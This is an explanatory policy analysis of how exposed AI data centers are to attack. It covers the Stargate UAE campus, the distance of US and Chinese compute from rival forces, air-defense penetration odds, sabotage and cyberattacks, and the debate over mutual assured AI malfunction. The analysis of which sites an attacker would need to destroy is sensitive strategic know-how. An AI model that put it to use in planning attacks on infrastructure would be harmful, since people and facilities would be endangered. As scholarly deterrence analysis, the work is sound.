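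Influence may be the American government's strongest reason to support the campus. A country that runs its AI on American chips has less reason to turn to Huawei, and Washington can attach conditions to the supply. Al Otaiba said in May 2026 that the UAE was "all in on American tech" and wasn't hedging. As the UAE's ambassador, he has reason to say so, but the country's reported break with China supports the claim. However, the arrangement weakens Washington's leverage over time, because the UAE keeps the chips it has already received and the new export status makes further purchases easier.

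Brookings warns that when data centers are hosted abroad, foreign intelligence services or insiders could steal chips or a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or secretly tamper with the systems. The 2025 agreement requires the UAE to prevent diversion of chips and to help check who uses the compute. These safeguards are aimed at smugglers and unauthorized customers. They would do less to stop an insider from copying a model, which is also a risk at data centers in the United States.

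Another concern in the Brookings analysis is that a host government may be able to use local law to compel a company to hand over data or change its operations. Even a close ally's interests can differ from Washington's. In Abu Dhabi, the state is also closely involved in the business, since the national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, controls G42. The two governments could limit this risk by treaty or contract, but only if they kept to the terms during a dispute.

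Brookings also fears that the United States could come to depend on compute that it can't quickly replace, which would give the host leverage and might commit American forces to defending the sites. The dependence is small so far, since the first 200 MW would be about 1% of the IT power that Epoch AI tracks worldwide. The full 5 GW would be more serious because it equals a sixth to a quarter of the power that Epoch AI projected American AI data centers would need by late 2027.

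The UAE also depends on the United States. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* reports that G42 has built four times as much computing capacity in the United States as in the UAE. That gives Washington some leverage of its own in a dispute, but the leverage wouldn't replace an Abu Dhabi data center that had gone out of service.

Diplomacy between the partners can do least about the risk of physical attack, because Iran isn't a party to their agreements. The Middle East Institute's *The impact of the Iran war on the Gulf's grand AI plans* argues that the strikes didn't scare the Gulf states away from AI and that the fundamentals haven't changed. Mohammed Suleiman, a senior fellow at the institute, told DW that the UAE still has the energy, land and political will, although its political risk has changed. This is a good answer to the prediction that the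 Gulf would give up, but it doesn't address the security objection, since energy and land don't protect a building from attack.

An adviser to data center operators told Bloomberg that local investors were undeterred, while some international ones preferred to wait. Khazna reported no slowdown in demand. The Next Web reported that another developer, Pure Data Center Group, had temporarily paused its investment decisions in the region. Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, warned that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies, the large projects could end up as high-tech real estate without servers. The war can also harm campuses that are not hit, because it has delayed hardware deliveries through the Strait of Hormuz.

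Brookings argues that the United States should decide which work can go to which country, and under what conditions. It doesn't conclude that hosting abroad is unacceptable. Its paper, which has funding from Google's charitable arm, sets out questions for later research and doesn't estimate how likely each danger is.

By that standard, inference for Gulf customers is the easiest to justify, because it can move elsewhere if a site fails, as long as the data is allowed to leave the country. Training a leading model there would expose newer and more valuable work to theft, and an attack could stop the run for months. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has described Stargate UAE as a way to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models, which is inference. But according to The Next Web, OpenAI will oversee both training and inference there.

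## Distance and conventional strike: the American and Chinese interiors compared

The Amazon data centers that Iran attacked were within a few hundred kilometers of its territory. Most AI compute in the United States and China is much farther from the other country's forces. Distance makes a conventional attack slower and harder, but it doesn't stop hackers, or saboteurs already inside the country. This matters for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which works only if rivals can credibly threaten each other's AI projects.

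### How far inland the compute is

The distances below are straight lines from each region's main data center areas, rounded to the nearest 50 km. The Canadian border runs partly through the Great Lakes, which don't count as seacoast here.

| Region | Nearest seacoast (km) | Nearest land border (km) |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | |
| Northern Virginia | 200 | 400 (Canada) |
| North and west-central Texas | 400–500 | 350–600 (Mexico) |
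| Western Tennessee | 550 | 950 (Canada) |
| Midwest (Ohio, Indiana, Wisconsin) | 700–1,200 | 200–400 (Canada) |
| **China** | | |
| Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou | 0–150 | 550–950 (Mongolia, North Korea, Vietnam) |
| Zhangjiakou | 300–350 | 350–400 (Mongolia) |
| Inner Mongolia | 450–550 | 250–300 (Mongolia) |
| Guizhou | 550 | 350 (Vietnam) |
| Ningxia and Gansu | 950–1,100 | 450–700 (Mongolia) |

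The most inland AI computing areas in the United States and China are about equally far from the sea, at 1,000 to 1,200 km. The hubs of China's inland program in Ningxia and Gansu are about as far from the sea as northern Indiana. Each country also has a large older cluster near the coast.

The larger difference is the distance to the rival's forces. The United States has air and naval bases in Japan and South Korea, within about 1,000 km of much of China's east coast. China has no known air base in the Americas, and the American areas in the table are at least about 9,000 km from the nearest Chinese territory.

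A land border matters only if an attacker can use the country on the other side. Inner Mongolia's data centers are close to Mongolia, but Mongolia is landlocked between China and Russia, so American aircraft couldn't reach it without crossing one of them.

### What distance changes

The drones that hit the Gulf data centers could not cross an ocean. An attacker on another continent needs long-range aircraft, ships or submarines that carry missiles closer, or ballistic missiles with a range of thousands of kilometers, and few countries have many of these.

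Distance also gives the defender time, though how much depends on the speed of the attack.

| Broad class | Typical speed | Extra time for 1,000 km more |
|---|---|---|
| Propeller drone | 180 km/h | 5.5 hours |
| Jet aircraft or subsonic cruise missile | 900 km/h | 1.1 hours |
| Long-range ballistic missile | 6 km/s | Under 3 minutes |

With an hour's warning, staff can leave, the defender can launch fighters, and the operator can save its work. An unfinished model with a trillion parameters takes up roughly 15 terabytes, including the data needed to resume training, and a 100-gigabit-per-second link could copy that in about 20 minutes. Being inland adds too little time for any of this against ballistic missiles, because their whole flight from another continent takes about half an hour.

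Aircraft and cruise missiles may have to pass several zones of air defense on the way inland. If each zone has an independent chance *q* of stopping an aircraft, the chance of getting through *n* zones is:

P = (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>

If each zone stops 30% of the aircraft that enter it (*q* = 30%), 70% would get past one zone but only 34% would get past three. This calculation assumes that the zones are independent, but real defenses aren't, because an attacker that disables the radar network in one zone may weaken the others.

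China relies heavily on such defenses. The Pentagon's 2023 report on the Chinese military described a dense network covering China's land area and the sea out to about 550 km from the coast. An aircraft flying in from the sea would therefore cross about 1,500 km of defended airspace to reach Ningxia or Gansu. The United States depends more on the oceans, warning radars and fighters. President Trump ordered a much larger missile shield in January 2025, but such a system takes years to build.

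American bases in Asia make up for some of the distance to China's interior. Most fighters can fly only about 1,000 km from their base and return without refueling, so a long campaign against an interior needs airfields in the region or a large fleet of tanker aircraft. The United States has such airfields, but Japan and South Korea might refuse to let it attack China from their territory, and Chinese missiles can reach the bases.

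Compute abroad may have none of this protection. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, say new AI data centers in southern Taiwan could give China another reason to seize that part of the island. They find it hard to imagine China attacking Malaysia, but think it might press the Malaysian government to cut American companies off from their data centers there.

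### Two unequal forces

The United States can carry out conventional attacks on another continent from its own territory. In June 2025, American bombers flew from Missouri, bombed nuclear facilities in Iran and returned without landing, refueling from tankers on the way. But Israel had already weakened Iran's air defenses, and China's are far stronger, so the raid is better evidence of the bombers' range than of their ability to get through Chinese defenses to targets in Gansu.

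China's reach is shorter but growing. Chinese bombers flew near Alaska in July 2024, though with Russian bombers and reportedly from a Russian airfield. In December 2025, the Pentagon disclosed that China had a conventional missile, the DF-27, with an estimated range of 5,000 to 8,000 km. According to The Tribune, it can reach Alaska, Hawaii and the northwestern continental United States. No other country is publicly known to have an operational conventional missile of intercontinental range (Erickson 2025, *China’s DF-27 Conventional ICBM & ASBM*).

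According to The Washington Times (2025), the same Pentagon report called the American homeland "increasingly vulnerable", partly because of conventional long-range strike. That is a fair description of the trend, but the change has so far been smaller for AI compute. None of the five largest campuses is in the northwest, and all the American areas in the table are beyond the missile's reported range. A successor missile with a somewhat longer range could reach them, possibly within the buildings' lifetime.

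Range also doesn't show how long either country could keep up an attack. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* (August 2026) describes the American arsenal as depleted and no longer able to deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan. A country short of weapons for a war over Taiwan would have few to spare for data centers deep inside China. China's weakness may be inexperience, because its forces haven't fought a major war since 1979. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), named after Chinese officers' phrase for the bad habits of a long peace, has a chapter on how opponents could exploit Chinese weaknesses.

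The number of sites adds to the imbalance. Epoch AI's database includes 15 sites in Texas alone but only a handful in all of China. A Chinese planner would therefore have many more large campuses to consider than an American planner would, and they would be across an ocean.

However, this comparison overstates the American advantage because the database covers China poorly. Most of China's compute is probably in dozens of smaller sites that outside analysts haven't located. China has much less compute to protect, but it may have at least as many places where it can keep an AI project going.

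The country that is behind in AI has the stronger reason to sabotage its rival. At present that is China, which is less able than the United States to strike its rival's interior with conventional weapons. The United States has less need to make such strikes while it leads.

American analysts have nevertheless begun to consider the reverse case, in which China comes close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at a wide range of tasks. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that American officials run a scenario exercise on when and how they might block a Chinese AGI project. An AI-generated summary on an OECD website, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), described this as a proposal for strikes. CNAS's own summary recommends only studying intervention, and the report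 also calls for diplomatic channels with China. Press reports did quote Jacob Stokes of CNAS as saying that conventional weapons could destroy data centers, but also that bombing them would cross a major threshold in US-China relations.

### Sabotage, drones and hackers

An attacker already inside the country doesn't have to cross the ocean or get past the air defenses. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled small drones into Russia and launched them near several air bases, one of them more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield* (Rough, 2025) considers a similar attack on data centers easy to imagine. Experts told Axios (*Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*) that American sites could be vulnerable to physical strikes, and that the Pentagon would have little spare capacity to replace what it lost. Earlier drone scares had also shown how poorly prepared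 American suburbs were.

The Ukrainian operation is good evidence that such attacks are possible far from the border, but weaker evidence that they could stop a large AI project. The drones hit aircraft parked in the open, whereas a campus has many separate buildings, and developers can use more than one campus. The operation also took Ukraine about a year and a half to prepare.

Infiltration is probably harder in China than in the United States because the Chinese government watches foreigners, vehicles and drone flights more closely. This difference may offset part of America's advantage in long-range weapons. But using agents on American soil would be a serious risk for China, since investigators might trace the attack to Beijing.

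Cyberattacks depend even less on geography. Rough cites a 2024 report that Ukrainian hackers destroyed 300 terabytes of data at a Russian data center whose customers included aerospace, energy and telecommunications companies. North Korean hackers breached a South Korean military data center in 2016 and stole about 235 gigabytes of classified files. Both cases show that states can breach important data centers from a distance, though neither was an attempt to stop an AI model's training.

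*AI Sovereignty* (2026) adds supply-chain attacks and information campaigns. A foreign government could, for example, amplify residents' existing anger about new data centers and the power and water projects they require. Local opposition has delayed or blocked several American campuses without foreign help, so such a campaign could slow construction at little risk to that government. It would have much less effect on a campus already running.

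The US Army has given similar warnings about the country as a whole. In an outlook for 2024 to 2034, quoted by Warrior Maven, it says the homeland will probably no longer be a sanctuary in a major war. The passage is about cyber and information operations and irregular attacks on easy targets, not bombers.

Vogt and Kollars think that keeping data centers at home gives large countries some protection against all but the most aggressive strategic attacks. They also warn that much of the economy could come to depend on a few dozen very large campuses, which would need protection against sabotage and cyberattacks as well as conventional strikes. These points are compatible because an interior location rules out many ways of attacking a campus, but the growing value of what is inside gives rivals more reason to use the ways that remain.

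### The risk of nuclear war

Even if a conventional attack could reach a data center, the attacker would have to consider how a nuclear-armed country might respond. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, arranges the possible actions against an AI project by severity, from cyberattacks through unattributed sabotage and conventional missile strikes to nuclear weapons. He expects China to be much less likely to take the more severe steps. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

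One danger is that the United States could mistake a conventional Chinese missile for a nuclear one. Before the Pentagon disclosed the DF-27, Delaney wrote that China seemed to have no long-range missile that the United States would recognize as non-nuclear. American officials now know of a conventional missile that can reach some U.S. states, but radar can't show them what kind of warhead an approaching missile carries.

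The same problem could arise in China's interior. Gansu has both a computing hub and one of the missile silo fields that researchers found in 2021. If American weapons entered the region during a crisis, Chinese leaders would have little time to work out whether the United States was attacking data centers or trying to destroy their nuclear forces.

Even without a misunderstanding, a country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on American soil would presumably be more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that firing missiles at a data center to uphold deterrence would risk nuclear escalation.

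Building data centers in remote places, as the original MAIM paper recommends, would reduce the number of people an attack killed. According to Vogt and Kollars, developers plan to build 67% of new American data centers in rural areas, where energy is cheaper. Fewer deaths might make retaliation less likely, but any missile strike would still be an attack on the target country's territory.

### The argument over MAIM

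Supporters of MAIM argue that AI projects are vulnerable in several ways. Hendrycks and Khoja point to expensive hardware in large, hot buildings, poor security at most AI companies, and a fragile chip supply chain. A country could fix these problems, but that would take time and money it needs for the AI race.

This argument leaves out distance, since the size and heat of a campus help a rival find it but don't bring it within range. The evidence on weapons range supports the claim that conventional weapons threaten data centers in the Gulf and, to a lesser degree, on China's east coast. It gives much less support to the claim that China could threaten the American interior in the same way. MAIM doesn't depend on missiles, however. It includes strikes as a last resort after covert sabotage and cyberattacks, neither of which requires long-range forces.

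Wildeford and Delaney find that MAIM lacks most of what made nuclear deterrence stable. A nuclear launch is a clear event that satellites and radar can detect, but AI progress is gradual, so a country could keep taking small steps without ever giving its rival an obvious moment to act. The rival might also miss the progress, or doubt that the technology was dangerous enough to justify war.

They also doubt that sabotage would work. The owner could rebuild a damaged data center, move training elsewhere, spread it over several sites or put it underground. A state that wasn't confident of success would struggle to make a convincing threat, and the other side could weaken the threat further by promising massive retaliation.

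Hendrycks and Khoja reply that Wildeford and Delaney hold MAIM to the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence relies on threatening punishment after an attack, while MAIM relies on threatening to disable a project before it succeeds. MAIM therefore doesn't require a secure ability to strike back, and a government may fear sabotage even if it could never prove who was responsible. This is a good answer to the objections about attribution and retaliation, but it doesn't resolve the doubt about whether sabotage would work, because the threat depends on having the means to disable a project.

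Hendrycks and Khoja propose that the missing red line be many AI systems developing the next generation of AI without human researchers. They expect this process to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that vague threats can deter. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, yet no country has taken the grid down.

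The red line has become harder to apply since September 2025. AI now writes most of the code at the leading American companies and does a growing share of their research, so the change from assistance to full automation may happen gradually, inside buildings that look the same from outside. A rival would need spies or access to the company's computers to notice it.

A supporter of MAIM who replied below Wildeford and Delaney's article accepts that limited visibility and doubts about whether an attack would work make MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence, but sees neither as a serious problem while security is poor and there are few leading data centers. The supporter suggests that states could agree to keep their compute centralized and unprotected, or threaten to sabotage anyone who built a large underground site. But a state that has been attacked may prefer to disperse and bury its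 data centers, as the UAE plans to do.

### Why a country might continue anyway

Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, objected that even if the sabotage works, a country loses its AI program whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked. The country may as well continue, they argued, and hope that the attack fails.

A simple calculation shows when this holds. Let *V* be the value a country puts on completing its project, *p* the chance that sabotage stops it, and *C* the additional damage if that happens. If stopping voluntarily is worth zero, continuing is worth:

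(1 − p) × V − p × C

If *C* is zero, the country does better by continuing unless sabotage is certain to succeed. If *C* is half of *V*, the threat deters only when *p* is above two-thirds. Distance and air defenses weaken the threat by lowering *p*. The danger of a wider war raises *C* but also makes the attacker less willing to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can be useful even if it doesn't stop the project. A country that expected sabotage would have to spend money on protection, which would slow it down, and it might choose less alarming methods of development. If it kept hardening its sites and refusing to negotiate, its rivals would at least know what it intended. They don't believe a state would continue against such a response whatever the consequences.

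Other critics question the underlying theory. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that such proposals assume there is some level of AI progress that outsiders can monitor and interrupt early enough. Lonergan's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) treats MAIM as an example of the hype about how AI will transform deterrence.

### How many sites an attacker would have to destroy

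A quantitative model published in 2026 estimates how much conventional attacks on compute could achieve. It combines a forecast of global compute with Epoch AI's data on how each country's chips are distributed among sites, then removes between 50% and 90% of one country's compute. According to this analysis, an attacker would have to destroy at least several dozen targets, including chip factories, to cause a delay of roughly one to five years.

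The count depends on companies continuing to put most new chips into ever larger campuses, in which case a few dozen sites could hold most of a country's compute. That is a reasonable assumption as long as single large sites remain cheaper and easier to run, but companies could change course after the first attack or even a credible threat. Microsoft already plans to train models across sites in two states. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that better algorithms and distributed training will eventually make very large data centers unnecessary for further progress.

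Present data also suggest that reaching the higher end of the range would require striking a very large number of sites. If the United States has about 72% of the world's AI compute, 90% of the American total is about 65% of the world's. All 99 sites in the Epoch AI database, including the foreign ones, hold an estimated 46%. An attacker trying to remove 90% of American compute would therefore have to find many sites outside the database, unless the database's coverage is near the top of the uncertainty range. The model also counts a campus as one target even if it has many separate buildings.

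In the model, China starts with 14% of world compute, and this share is assumed to fall to 9% by the time of an attack because of tighter controls on imports, smuggling and rented chips. The smaller total makes the task look easier for the United States, but the estimate of the number of Chinese sites is less reliable than the American one because the data were sparse.

The author considers a preemptive Chinese attack almost infeasible, because China would have to destroy many more targets with forces much less able to operate far from home. An American attack would be enormously difficult too. Destroying dozens of sites across a nuclear-armed country would also look like the start of a general war rather than a limited strike.

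The model covers only the physical destruction of compute and related factories. It therefore doesn't show that MAIM would fail if states relied on cyberattacks, and its author leaves open whether cyberattacks or economic pressure might deter a rival. Nobody has published an equally detailed estimate for cyberattacks.

Delaney has put rough probabilities on the whole chain of events. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he sees a 60% chance that China would take action that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then another 60% chance that the United States would back down:

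0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.25

These are one researcher's judgments, and they cover every kind of sabotage, so the chance that conventional strikes on the American interior would cause the same result must be lower.

Delaney notes that people who favor MAIM should want remote sites and avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what was happening there and would have less reason to use missiles; people who would rather the United States kept racing should want hardened sites and distributed training. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favors making the AI industry more resilient, but to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI rather than to win the race.
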